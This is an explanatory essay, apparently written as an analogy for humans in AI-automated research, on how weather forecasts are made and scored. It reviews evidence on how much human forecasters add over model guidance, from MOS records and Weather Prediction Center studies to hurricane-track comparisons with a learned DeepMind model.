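# Weather forecasting as an analogy for human researchers in AI-automated research

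## How weather forecasts are made and how a forecaster's contribution is measured

Weather forecasters once predicted temperature, wind, rain and other conditions at a given place and time themselves, using charts and experience. Computer models now do most of that work, and a forecaster usually starts from a computer forecast, called guidance, and decides whether to change it. Since 1966, the United States National Weather Service has scored its forecasters against the guidance they received, which provides an unusually long record of how much accuracy people still added as the models improved.

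If that record shows machines taking over forecasters' predictive work, it may have implications for researchers whose work AI is taking over. In AI-automated research, AI systems carry out most of the steps while people set the aims, direct the work or check it. Few writers have compared forecasters with researchers in this position at length. What the comparison suggests depends on what the forecasting scores measure, and that depends on how forecasts are made.

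### From observations to the issued forecast

A forecast of tomorrow's high temperature in Omaha begins with readings from weather balloons, buoys, satellites and other instruments. The computer needs values on a regular grid, so a step called data assimilation converts the unevenly spaced readings into a gridded estimate of the atmosphere's current state. A numerical model then calculates how that state will change. Shenolikar, Ruti and Chung (Eos, October 2025) explain that numerical weather prediction treats the atmosphere as a fluid, solves the equations of fluid motion, and adds simplified estimates of processes that those equations leave out. The method became useful in the 1950s and 1960s, when computers became fast enough to finish a forecast before the weather arrived. Suppose, to use an invented number, that the model predicts a high of 88°F.

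A single model run gives little indication of how reliable it is, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the starting conditions can lead to very different outcomes. Weather services therefore use an ensemble, a set of runs with slightly different starting conditions or different models. Averaging the runs cancels some of the errors, and the spread between them shows how uncertain the forecast is. If 14 of 50 runs predict rain in Omaha, the ensemble forecast is a 28% chance of rain.

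Models also err in repeatable ways. One may run too cool at the same station for months. Post-processing corrects such errors statistically, using the model's own past mistakes, and its classic form is model output statistics (MOS), which the National Weather Service was using extensively by 1973. A simpler method appears in the work of Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014). It keeps a running estimate $B$ of the model's bias at each grid point and updates it with the latest error:

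$$B_{new} = (1-w)\,B_{past} + w\,B_{current}$$

The computer subtracts $B_{new}$ from the next forecast. The centre set $w$ at 2%, so if the stored bias is zero and today's forecast is 10°F too warm, the stored bias rises to only 0.2°F. In Omaha the stored bias is −2°F, so the 88°F forecast becomes 90°F.

The National Blend of Models is the National Weather Service's automated combination of many models and ensembles. For most elements, it corrects each input using that input's errors over roughly the past 60 to 120 days and gives more weight to the inputs that have recently done well. Because this period is so long, the corrections can be out of date when the weather changes. In *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*, Manikin and Rudack give the example of the first heat wave of a season, when the correction still reflects the end of winter and spring and raises forecast temperatures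 that are already high. For visibility and the probability of precipitation, there is no good gridded analysis of what happened, so forecasters and researchers chose the weights themselves, by a process that Manikin and Rudack call very subjective.

All of this output is guidance, which means any automated forecast that a human forecaster sees before issuing their own. (In 1966 the guidance itself came from people, forecasters at a national centre who advised the local offices. Statistical products replaced them for temperature in 1970 and for the chance of rain in 1972.)

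Then comes the human edit. Novak and colleagues describe how it worked in 2012 at the Weather Prediction Center, the National Weather Service's national centre for rain and medium-range forecasts. A rain forecaster studied observations of moisture, lift and instability, compared the models, and drew contours of expected rainfall by hand, which software converted into a grid. Fresh observations mattered most in the first 6 to 12 hours. Beyond 36 hours the forecasters worked almost entirely by blending model output according to their own judgement. For temperatures three to seven days ahead, they assigned weights to the various models and could then alter the result at any of 448 points across the country. In Omaha, say, the forecaster expects a bank of cloud that the models have handled badly all week, lowers the 90°F to 87°F, and issues that. (The editing is lighter now: for days 4 to 7 the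 centre makes only minor changes to the National Blend.)

A learned weather model replaces only the middle of this chain. It is a neural network that has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another, and it predicts the next state without solving the equations. The main gain so far is in speed. Eos reports that the chip maker NVIDIA estimates its FourCastNet model may run up to 45,000 times faster than the leading European numerical model, though the comparisons are imperfect. The network still needs observations to start from, and its output can go through the same post-processing as any other model's. Manikin and Rudack list two learned models among the inputs to version 5.0 of the National Blend, scheduled for April 2026. The forecaster in Omaha can use a learned model as guidance alongside the other models.

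### Three scores

Verification means scoring a forecast against something that does not depend on the forecaster's opinion, which for weather is what the instruments recorded. The instruments are not perfect, and a human analyst at the Weather Prediction Center checks the rainfall map used as the truth. But Novak and colleagues found the same ranking of human and model when they used an alternative analysis instead of that map.

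Temperature forecasts are usually scored by their mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses, whether too high or too low. If forecasts for three days are 2°F too high, 3°F too low and 1°F too high, the mean absolute error is 2°F. If the average took direction into account, these misses would cancel to zero and the forecasts would look perfect.

Forecasts of the chance of rain need a different score. The Brier score takes the forecast probability $p$, sets the outcome $o$ to 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, and averages the squared difference:

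$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if rain comes and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

Heavy rain is rare, so a forecaster who never predicted it would be right on most days. This makes the percentage of correct forecasts nearly useless as a measure. The threat score deals with this by leaving out the days when heavy rain was neither forecast nor observed.

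$$\text{Threat score} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

The threat score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives a made-up year of rain forecasts with 82 hits, 23 misses, 38 false alarms and 222 correctly forecast dry days. 83% of these forecasts were right, but the threat score is only 0.57 because it leaves out the correctly forecast dry days. The Weather Prediction Center has tracked its day-ahead rain forecasts by this score since 1961, according to Sukovich (2014). The Center uses area instead of days, dividing the area where forecast and observed rain overlap by the total area that either one covers, according to its *Threat Score and Bias Computation*.

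If a forecaster puts a storm one county too far east, the threat score penalizes the error twice, as a miss in the county where the rain fell and as a false alarm in the county where it was forecast.

### Added value, and how it can mislead

Added value is the percentage by which a human-edited forecast improves on a stated automated baseline, by a stated score. For an error score such as the mean absolute error or the Brier score, where lower is better, the formula is

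$$\text{Added value} = 100 \times \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{human error}}{\text{baseline error}}$$

For the threat score, the baseline's score is instead subtracted from the human's, and the difference is again divided by the baseline's score. Results are often published this way. The Weather Prediction Center, for instance, charts its yearly "percent improvement over NWP" (numerical weather prediction) from 1993 onwards.

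Two invented cases show the scale. Suppose that over a season the guidance for Omaha's high temperature misses by 4.0°F on average and the human forecast by 3.8°F. The added value is 0.2 divided by 4.0, or 5%. Nobody planning a picnic would notice. Now suppose that heavy rain falls on 70 occasions:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30 | 40 | 50 | 30/120 = 0.25 |
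| Human | 36 | 34 | 38 | 36/108 = 0.33 |

The human caught six more events and raised twelve fewer false alarms, which improved the threat score by a third. The threat score starts low for rare events, so a modest improvement is a large percentage gain and doesn't mean the forecaster is six or seven times better at rain than at temperature. The percentage also depends on which score is used. Meteorologists also use a skill score, which divides the gain by the difference between the baseline and a perfect forecast. By that measure, the gain is 11% for rain and still 5% for temperature.

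The percentage means even less without the name of the baseline. A raw model run, a MOS forecast and a bias-corrected ensemble may all be available for the same afternoon in Omaha, and the ensemble is usually much harder to beat than the raw run. If the ensemble in the temperature example misses by 3.7°F, the same human forecast that was 5% better than the MOS guidance is about 3% worse than the ensemble.

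The baseline has sometimes been chosen for practical reasons rather than quality. *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output* (Dallavalle and Dagostaro, 2004) compares local forecasts since 1966 with the "official" guidance. The data-collection software determined which product counted as official, and it was not necessarily the newest or most accurate. From 1993 to 2002 the official product came from one ageing model, and for many of the years the paper covers, forecasters could consult two or more guidance packages. A forecaster who only copied a better package could have been credited with improving on the official one. The baseline also changed partway through some long records, as it did for the Weather Prediction Center's temperature forecasts in 1998.

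Timing can also inflate the forecaster's measured contribution. Under its *Verification Procedures* (2009), the National Weather Service compared the public forecast issued at about 4 a.m. local time with guidance from the model run that started at 0000 UTC, which in Omaha in winter is 6 p.m. the previous evening. The forecaster could therefore look at about ten hours of newer observations, so part of any gain over the guidance comes from newer data. People who use the forecast benefit from that data whoever supplied it, but the time difference matters a good deal when measuring what human judgement contributes.

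<br>

The delays at the Weather Prediction Center were similar. Its overnight rain forecast came out five hours after the American global model's output and three hours after the European model's. For a fairer test, Novak and colleagues used an automated ensemble product that was built from the same models the forecasters could see and was released about an hour before their deadline for the first day's forecast. They also compared the centre's preliminary temperature forecast with MOS guidance that arrived four hours later and so used later data.

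Even a fair percentage covers only part of what a forecaster might contribute. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three kinds of goodness in a forecast: consistency (whether it matches what the forecaster believes), quality (how well it matches what happened) and value (how much decision makers benefit from using it). A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value. The percentage measures added quality, so the common term "added value" is a misnomer in Murphy's vocabulary, and Novak and colleagues avoid it for that reason.

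The improvement a forecaster makes to a forecast's score can differ greatly from its value to users. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) sets out a simple model in which a user can pay a cost $C$ for protection against bad weather, or go unprotected and lose $L$ if it comes. Protection saves money on average when the probability of bad weather exceeds $C/L$. Suppose a fruit grower can spend $1,000 to protect a $10,000 crop from frost, and so should act at any probability above 10%, while a builder's threshold is 60%. If the guidance gives a 30% chance of frost, the forecaster raises it to 40%, and frost comes, the Brier score for that night improves by 27%. Neither user acts differently, though, because both probabilities are above the grower's threshold and below the builder's. If the forecaster raises 9% to 11% on another night and frost comes again, the score improves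 by only about 4%, but the grower now protects the crop and is $9,000 better off.

The gap between a forecast's quality and its value narrows when there are many users. Palmer and Richardson cite Murphy's 1966 result that the value of a probability forecast, averaged over all cost-loss ratios between 0 and 1, equals a standard skill score based on the Brier score. Quality is therefore a reasonable stand-in for value if users are spread evenly over those ratios. Real users may not be, and the model also assumes that they receive the probability, understand it and act on it. A forecaster's phone call explaining to a mayor what a 40% chance means may change the mayor's decision but would not affect the score.

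That kind of help is much harder to measure than forecast quality, which has been scored since the 1960s. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022) describes the agency as still in the early stages of pursuing objective information on value. User feedback, such as satisfaction surveys, is a partial and subjective substitute.

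## What the scores show about forecasters' added value

In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver cited National Weather Service statistics showing that forecasters improved on the computer guidance by about 25% for rain and about 10% for temperature. He wrote that these percentages had stayed roughly constant even though the computer models had improved a great deal, which contradicts the simple story that people have added less and less to the computer's forecast for decades.

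Both accounts use scores from the same agency. Most of the conflict between them comes from the choice of baseline.

### Local forecasts against MOS

In the longest record, Dallavalle and Dagostaro compared forecasts from local offices with the official guidance at 80 stations from April 1966 to 2004, splitting each year into a warm season (April to September) and a cool one. The local forecasters were consistently more accurate than the guidance for daytime highs. Their margin stayed fairly steady in the warm season but varied more from year to year in the cool season.

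For overnight lows, however, the forecasters' margin over the guidance was very small in the warm season and kept shrinking in the cool season. For the chance of rain, the forecasters usually scored better, but the guidance scored better on the second day's forecast in the warm season of 2003 and in the cool seasons just before and after it. So scores from the same offices and years support the claim of decline for overnight lows but contradict it for summer highs.

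Even the shrinking margins are hard to interpret, because some changes in the guidance had little to do with better meteorology. Until the mid-1980s, MOS predicted the high and low of the calendar day, while forecasters predicted the daytime high and the overnight low. Suppose the temperature falls to 30°F before dawn, and a cold front then lowers it to 15°F by midnight. A MOS forecast of 15°F would be right for the calendar day but 15°F too cold for the overnight low, which is what the agency scored. The guidance became substantially more accurate once the agency changed the MOS definition to match the forecasters'. Some of the forecasters' earlier lead probably came from this mismatch.

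Another jump came in 2002, when the agency replaced its ageing official product with MOS from the Global Forecast System (GFS), the American global model. Guidance for temperatures 60 hours ahead improved sharply over the next two years. This improvement could narrow the forecasters' measured lead over the guidance even if their own forecasts stayed just as accurate.

A 2005 study by Jeffrey Baars and Clifford Mass compared National Weather Service forecasts with a harder baseline, the average of MOS forecasts from three models. It covered 29 locations across the country from August 2003 to August 2004. By most measures, the average matched or beat the forecasters at nearly all locations, and a weighted average did better still. The forecasters did best on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

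In this period, Dallavalle and Dagostaro still found local forecasters more accurate than MOS on daytime highs. Forecasters did worse in Baars and Mass's comparison because it set them against the average of three MOS forecasts instead of a single one, and computing that average takes no knowledge of meteorology.

Ruth and colleagues updated the long comparison in 2009, and Weather Service developers later extended it through the winter of 2013–14. The developers also tested MOS on the European model, a product the agency had not yet put into operation. Over the two years to September 2014, the human forecasts of the chance of rain were more accurate than the American MOS but less accurate than the European MOS. The European product also beat the forecasters on overnight lows and was nearly as accurate on daytime highs. Whether people still appeared to add value in 2014 therefore depended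 on which of the two products they were compared with.

### The Weather Prediction Center from 1993 to 2012

The Weather Prediction Center's forecasters could see most of the model guidance available in the United States, including output from other countries' models. Novak and colleagues scored the forecasters' work against baselines ranging from raw model runs to corrected ensembles.

The main test for rain was the threat score for day-ahead forecasts of at least one inch in 24 hours. Over two decades, the forecasters scored 20–40% better than the GFS and the North American Mesoscale model (NAM), a regional model. Their lead over the European model was smaller, at 5–15% between 2008 and 2012, but it nearly doubled during those five years. Novak and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have been learning when to depart from the European forecast.

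All three raw models predicted an inch of rain over too small an area, an error that a computer can correct automatically. To correct for this, Novak and colleagues rescaled the amounts in each forecast to match the amounts that fell, without moving the rain. They left the NAM out of this test because it was already so far behind. The forecasters still beat the rescaled GFS and European forecasts in 2011 and 2012, so correcting the total area of rain didn't account for their whole lead.

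The forecasters did not beat the automated ensemble. In 2012, their threat scores for an inch of rain were statistically indistinguishable from the ensemble's, both one day and three days ahead. Several meteorologists had argued that people would help most with dangerous weather, so Novak and colleagues also examined rainfall of three inches or more. One day ahead, the forecasters beat the European model in both years and the GFS in 2012, but only matched the ensemble. Three days ahead, they did not score significantly better than any of the main automated forecasts.

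The forecasters may have added a small gain that was lost in the noise over two years, particularly for three-inch rainfalls, which are rare. But they had the same models as the ensemble and extra time (almost four hours for the third day), and their scores were still statistically tied with the ensemble's.

The temperature results are similar. From 2007 to 2012, the center's preliminary forecasts of daytime highs three to seven days ahead were 7–9% more accurate than MOS guidance that was eight hours older. They were only 4–5% more accurate than the next MOS guidance, but this still shows that the forecasters added value, because that guidance came out four hours after their forecasts. On a national grid in 2012, their final forecasts were significantly better than every raw model in the comparison.

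Bias correction removed the forecasters' lead. On days 5 to 7, the corrected average of the European ensemble was significantly more accurate than their forecasts. The forecasters had access to European guidance, and the ensemble run arrived about nine hours before they issued their final forecast. On average, issuing the corrected ensemble average unchanged would have given the public a better temperature forecast for those days.

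| Weather Prediction Center forecast | Automated baseline | How the forecasters did |
|---|---|---|
| An inch of rain, day 1, 1993–2012 | GFS and NAM, raw | 20–40% better |
| An inch of rain, day 1, 2008–12 | European model, raw | 5–15% better |
| An inch of rain, days 1 and 3, 2012 | Bias-corrected ensemble | No significant difference |
| Daytime high, days 3–7, 2007–12 | GFS MOS, eight hours older | 7–9% better |
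| Daytime high, days 3–7, 2007–12 | GFS MOS, four hours newer | 4–5% better |
| Daytime high, days 5–7, 2012 | Bias-corrected European ensemble | Significantly worse |

Over the 30 years of the temperature record, the forecasters' gain over the statistical guidance shrank, then recovered to about 5% in the last seven years. The decline is partly an artefact of the baseline changing to a newer version of the guidance in 1998, since the forecasters had beaten the older version by more.

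Novak and colleagues offer two reasons for the recovery, both of which would make the human forecast better. In 2004 the forecasters got software that let them weight the different models and ensembles, and by 2008 they were reliably receiving the European guidance. Some of the recovery may also have come from MOS getting worse. Updates to the GFS in 2010 and 2011 changed the model's biases, so MOS's corrections no longer fitted it as well, and forecasters would have appeared to add more even if they had done nothing new.

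#### Large edits

The best evidence for human judgement in this study comes from the occasions when forecasters strongly disagreed with MOS. In 2012, small changes to the MOS temperature improved it by about 5%. When forecasters changed it by more than 8°F, which they rarely did, they usually moved it in the right direction and cut the error by about 15% on average.

This is limited evidence that forecasters add something the computers lack, because the baseline is again MOS. A forecaster who sees that the European ensemble is 10°F warmer than MOS can make a large and successful edit by moving towards the ensemble. That takes some judgement about which guidance to trust, but it isn't the same as spotting something that all the computers missed. Large edits to the best ensemble would be a much stronger test, and Novak and colleagues call for repeating the analysis against better guidance and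 for the most important weather situations.

One result looks better for the forecasters. Their 2012 maps of sea-level pressure, which show where storms and fronts will be, matched the observed patterns better than the American and European models and their ensemble averages at every range from three to seven days. The lead over all of them was statistically significant only on day 6. None of these ensembles had received the bias correction that improved the temperature forecasts so much, so it isn't clear that the forecasters would still have led against corrected ensembles.

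Novak and colleagues concluded that it was "premature to claim superiority by the human forecaster". They also warned against generalizing too far from their results, because they had tested only two kinds of forecast and had only two years of data comparing forecasters with the strongest rain guidance. At the time, nobody was routinely producing corrected guidance of this kind for wind, cloud cover and visibility. The study scored single best guesses, so it doesn't show whether a person can improve the probabilities from an ensemble.

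### How constant were Silver's percentages?

Silver's figure of 25% for rain falls within the 20–40% improvement that the Weather Prediction Center's forecasters made over the two American models. Novak and colleagues also agree with him that this percentage stayed about the same for two decades. Silver's figure measures forecasters' improvement over ordinary model output, so it can be true even though they tied with the bias-corrected ensemble.

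A constant percentage can also hide quite a large change in what people contribute. The GFS threat score for an inch of rain rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. Suppose that the forecasters were 30% better in both years (an illustrative figure from the middle of the range). Then

$$0.30 \times 0.14 = 0.042 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.30 \times 0.25 = 0.075$$

The human contribution nearly doubled when measured in points of threat score. For temperature, a steady percentage gain shrinks in absolute terms, because the score is an error and errors fall as forecasts improve. A 10% gain removes 0.6°F of error when the guidance misses by 6°F, but only 0.4°F when it misses by 4°F. With the percentage flat in both cases, forecasters would be adding more to rain forecasts and less to temperature forecasts.

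At its long-term rate of improvement, the GFS would have taken about 13 years to reach the forecasters' 2012 score for predicting rain. An earlier calculation gave 14 years for 2001, so the forecasters' lead had barely changed. They relied on the GFS and other models to stay ahead, and their yearly scores generally rose and fell with the GFS's, with a correlation of 0.88.

Silver's 10% figure for temperature is harder to defend. The forecasters' 7–9% gain over the older MOS comes close, but switching to the newer MOS nearly halves it. The long record shows a gain of only about 5% in its last seven years. Its forecasts came out 13 hours after the MOS guidance, but that delay would have raised the forecasters' gain, so it can't explain why the gain falls short of Silver's number. Silver also wrote that the percentage had been stable, whereas Novak and colleagues found a 30-year decline with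 a late recovery. The 1998 change of baseline explains some of that movement, but it isn't clear how much. The choice of baseline therefore explains only part of the conflict over temperature.

### The National Blend of Models

In 2016 the National Weather Service introduced the National Blend, which turned the harder kind of baseline from 2012 into everyday guidance. Huntemann, Plumb and Ruth compared a test run of version 2.0 with the official human-edited forecasts from July to October 2016. The Blend came out about three hours before the official forecast, so forecasters again had slightly more time.

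For temperature, the Blend and the official forecasts were about equally accurate. The Blend scored better when the developers compared both with a gridded analysis of the weather, but this comparison was somewhat unfair because the Blend uses the same analysis to correct its errors, so its corrections fit the quirks of the analysis as well as the weather. In a fairer test against readings from 1,319 weather stations, the advantage mostly disappeared.

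Average wind speed errors were comparable too, but Huntemann and colleagues found that systems that consistently forecast winds too weak could have a low average error and still score badly on predicting the right category of wind. The category score probably matters more to a sailor worried about gales.

These results cover only four months, all from summer and early autumn, but they suggest that the tie between forecasters and corrected ensembles at the Weather Prediction Center was not unique to that office.

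The same comparison for recent years would be very useful, now that the Blend has had several more upgrades. But on the Weather Prediction Center's *WPC Verification* page, the three-way comparison of the Blend, the center and the official local forecasts stops in December 2019. The page also has yearly rain and temperature charts up to 2024 and monthly ones up to March 2025, but the rain charts compare the forecasters with numerical model guidance, and many of the temperature charts use MOS.

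Some of the center's newer temperature charts also count only the stations where forecasters changed the MOS value. A supervisor can use these charts to see whether the edits were worthwhile. They don't show the gain over the whole forecast, because they leave out the stations where forecasters accepted the guidance. If forecasters improve the forecasts at 20 out of 100 stations by 10% and leave the rest alone, the gain across all 100 is only 2%, assuming similar errors everywhere.

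The missing years may matter less than they seem to for days 4 to 7. The center now makes only minor changes to the Blend for those days, so a comparison would mostly score the Blend against itself. For shorter forecasts, the center's lead over raw models can't make up for the missing years, because that lead also existed in 2012.

### Hurricane tracks and the first learned models

Hurricanes provide the most recent test, and the first in which learned weather models play a large part. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of where each storm's centre will be and how strong its strongest winds will be, up to five days ahead. Its staff later reconstruct what the storm did and score the forecasts against that reconstruction.

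The center's standard skill score compares the official forecast with CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that uses the storm's recent motion and the behavior of past storms, but no data on the current state of the atmosphere. In 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were 72% better than CLIPER5 two days ahead. Most of that improvement could have come from the computer models the forecasters consulted, so the score doesn't show how much the forecasters themselves added. Measuring their contribution requires comparing the official forecast with those models' forecasts.

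Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, made that comparison on identical sets of forecasts. The hardest guidance to beat had usually been a consensus, an average of several models that may also correct for their past errors. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts had about the same skill as the best consensus aids. The center used no learned models in its operations until late June 2025, so for most of this period its forecasters did about as well as an average of conventional models. Still, Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the center's Atlantic track errors in 2024 were the lowest on record at every forecast range.

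In 2025 the forecasters beat the main consensus aids in the Atlantic, but a learned model from Google DeepMind, whose output they could see, did slightly better than they did from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the DeepMind model beat the official forecasts from 48 to 120 hours ahead, even though those forecasts set accuracy records there from 24 to 120 hours.

The timing of the comparison probably favoured the forecasters. They release a forecast about three hours after its official starting time, and many model runs finish too late for them to use. The center therefore takes the previous run, which is 6 or 12 hours old, and shifts it to match the storm's latest position. Forecasters can meanwhile look at new satellite images and aircraft measurements, so a model that outscores them does so with older information.

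One season provides few independent tests. The center made 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because the DeepMind model wasn't available yet. The model's training data included thousands of reconstructed storm histories of the kind the center uses for scoring, which may have given it a small advantage. But a storm's observed and reconstructed positions often differ by only 5 to 10 miles, while the official two-day Atlantic forecasts missed by an average of 53 nautical miles.

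Press coverage made the DeepMind model's 2025 win sound larger than it was. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that learned models had beaten the official forecast at nearly every range. The Hurricane Center's own comparison of matched forecasts is a better guide. It shows the DeepMind model ahead in the Atlantic only up to 72 hours, and the Center calls that lead slight.

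Preliminary scores for the 2026 season, through 6 September, are similar to those for 2025. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) published the scores, which come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, and cover the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific together. The DeepMind model had smaller average track errors than the official forecast and all other publicly available guidance. This makes it harder to dismiss the 2025 results as a fluke.

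A much larger number comes from DeepMind's August 2026 paper in *Nature*, which lists several Hurricane Center staff among its authors. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain of a full day. The company measured this gain against other models rather than human forecasters, using the European ensemble for track and HWRF, a specialised American hurricane model, for intensity. Official forecasters had long been combining models like these into better forecasts, which is why the new model can be a full day ahead of other models but only slightly ahead of the Hurricane Center.

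#### Where the hurricane forecasters still lead

The forecasters did better on storm intensity. In the Atlantic in 2025, they beat all the models 12 and 96 hours ahead and were about level with DeepMind's model at the other ranges. In the eastern Pacific, they were comparable to the best consensus aids at most ranges, and at least one of those aids beat them at several.

Between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts also caught more episodes of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (about 35 mph) in a day, than the real-time guidance did in both oceans. They also had a higher threat score, which penalizes false alarms, so they didn't catch more just by predicting rapid intensification more often. But in the eastern Pacific, where the samples are small, some models had lower intensity errors than the forecasters in these cases at longer ranges. Rapid intensification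 is probably the clearest recent example of forecasters adding accuracy in difficult weather, although DeepMind's model was available for only part of the 2025 season.

Over the same three years, official track forecasts also changed less from one forecast to the next than the leading consensus aids did. Evacuation planners may value this consistency even when the average error is no lower.

Dan Brown, the Hurricane Center's operations chief, argues in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that specialists are more important than ever. He says individual models can swing wildly between runs, and an algorithm that gives the probability of a track doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data. He may be right about the job as a whole, but forecasters already do what he describes, and their 2025 track forecasts were still slightly less accurate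 than a single model's over much of the forecast range. The center added that model to some of its consensus aids in 2026, so the averages that forecasters used to match should also become harder to beat.

### What the forecasters' written discussions add

Forecasters write a short discussion to accompany each official hurricane forecast, covering the observations, the models and the reasons for the forecast. If human judgement contains information that the numbers lack, some of it should be in this text. Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity*, tested whether a computer could use that information.

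The researchers trained neural networks to predict how a storm's winds would change over the next 24 hours. One version received 13 measurements of the storm and its surroundings, such as its current strength and the humidity of the air around it. Another received the same measurements plus the written discussion. The researchers trained the networks on storms from 2002 to 2019, chose settings using data from 2020 and 2021, and ran the final test on 1,150 cases from 66 storms in 2022 and 2023.

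Adding the text cut the average error from 9.89 to 8.90 knots, or 10%. Because cases from the same storm resemble each other, Azizi and colleagues tested the result by repeatedly resampling whole storms. The 95% range for the gain was 0.32 to 1.70 knots, so the gain was unlikely to be due to chance. A different design that followed each storm through time had a smaller gain of 0.59 knots, and the range for that gain included zero.

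This 10% is not a reliable measure of the human contribution, for two reasons. First, the discussions usually came out three hours after the measurements, so the text could reflect newer observations. Second, the discussions often include computer models' predictions and sometimes the official forecast. Azizi and colleagues removed the forecast table at the end of each discussion, but not every mention of the forecast in the text. The network may have used forecasts that forecasters had already made with far better guidance than its own 13 measurements.

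The researchers tested which words mattered. Hiding the numbers in the text made little difference to a network that used only the discussions, so the network probably wasn't just copying wind speeds. Removing sentences with words about intensity, such as "weaken" or "eyewall", made it much less accurate. But a sentence saying that the storm should strengthen quickly can reveal the official forecast without any numbers. The researchers also looked for discussions with openly personal judgements, such as "I think", but found too few to show whether that kind of judgement helped.

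On the same set of forecasts, the official human forecast had an average error of 7.69 knots, about 14% lower than the 8.97 knots of the network given the forecasters' written discussions of their reasoning. This isn't a fair measure of added value either, because the forecasters also had the full set of operational models. The experiment shows that the discussions contain useful information about a storm, but not how much of it the forecasters worked out themselves and how much they learned from a model.

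### Which claim of decline the evidence supports

How forecasters' added value has changed over the decades depends on the baseline. For rain, their percentage gain over raw American models held up for twenty years, and their gain over the European model grew. For temperature, their gain over MOS fell and then partly recovered.

Forecasters' lead in average accuracy has mostly disappeared for the weather elements on which they have been compared with the best automated forecast available at about the same time. By 2004, an average of three MOS forecasts could match local forecasters. By 2012, corrected ensembles matched the national center's rain forecasts and beat its later temperature forecasts. In 2025, a learned model was slightly more accurate than forecasters on hurricane tracks over much of the forecast range. Storm intensity is the main exception in the recent scores, and averages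 may hide an advantage that forecasters still have in rare events.

These tests come from different offices and cover different kinds of weather, so their results don't form a single series. Nobody scored the same forecasters against the best available baseline every year from the 1970s onwards. The evidence that forecasters' lead has largely gone is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of decline.

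## Why a better model leaves less for a person to add

Forecasters can lose their lead over the model's guidance without getting worse at forecasting, because a better model leaves fewer and smaller errors for them to correct. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger data, using each set's past errors to choose the weights, and found that the combination could be more accurate than either set alone. Applying the same algebra to a weather model and a forecaster shows how quickly the forecaster's contribution can disappear.

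### The best mix of two forecasts

Suppose that neither the model nor the forecaster is consistently too high or too low. Let $m$ be the typical size of the model's error, $h$ the typical size of the human's error, and $r$ the correlation between the two. If $r$ is 0, the model's miss on a given day gives no clue to the human's. If $r$ is 1, they always miss in the same direction and in proportion. (The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight than the mean absolute error does.)

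If the human forecast gets a weight of $w$ and the model gets the rest, the combined forecast's error is the same mix of the two separate errors. Its average squared error is therefore

$$w^2h^2 + (1-w)^2m^2 + 2w(1-w)rmh$$

The weight on the human that makes this as small as possible is

$$w = \frac{m^2 - rmh}{m^2 + h^2 - 2rmh}$$

and with that weight the combined forecast has an error variance, or average squared error, of

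$$\frac{m^2h^2(1-r^2)}{m^2 + h^2 - 2rmh}$$

Take a forecaster in Omaha whose typical error is 4°F, and suppose that the correlation with the model's errors is 0.5. The forecaster stays equally good while the model improves:

| Model's error | Best weight on the human | Error of the best mix | Gain over the model alone | Error if the human always gets half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4°F | 50% | 3.46°F | 13% | 3.46°F |
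| 3°F | 23% | 2.88°F | 4% | 3.04°F |
| 2°F | 0% | 2.00°F | 0% | 2.65°F |

The human's contribution shrinks much faster than the model's error. Cutting the model's error by a quarter, from 4°F to 3°F, removes more than two-thirds of the gain from including the human, and halving the error to 2°F removes all of the gain.

With the best weights, the combined forecast is never less accurate than the model's, because the human's weight can be zero. But people don't automatically find the best weights. If a forecaster got used to giving their own forecast and the model's equal weight when the model's error was 4°F, and keeps doing so as the model improves, their error will be slightly larger than the model's when the model's falls to 3°F and 32% larger when it falls to 2°F. Something like this may explain why the corrected European ensemble beat the Weather Prediction Center's longer-range temperature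 forecasts in 2012.

### Errors in common

The best weight on the human reaches zero when $r = m/h$. If the model's error is 3°F and the human's is 4°F, the human stops helping at a correlation of 0.75. If the model's error is 2°F, the human stops helping at 0.5. So as the model improves, the forecaster's errors have to be less and less like the model's for the forecaster to be of any use. (Above the limit, the formula gives the human a negative weight, which means moving the forecast away from what the human predicted. An office that won't do that should just issue the model's forecast.)

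Keeping the errors different is hard when both forecasts start from the same evidence. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, concludes that combining forecasts is unlikely to help if they all draw on the same or highly overlapping information. Forecasters and models share most of their observations, and forecasters also read the model guidance before issuing their own forecasts, which raises $r$ further.

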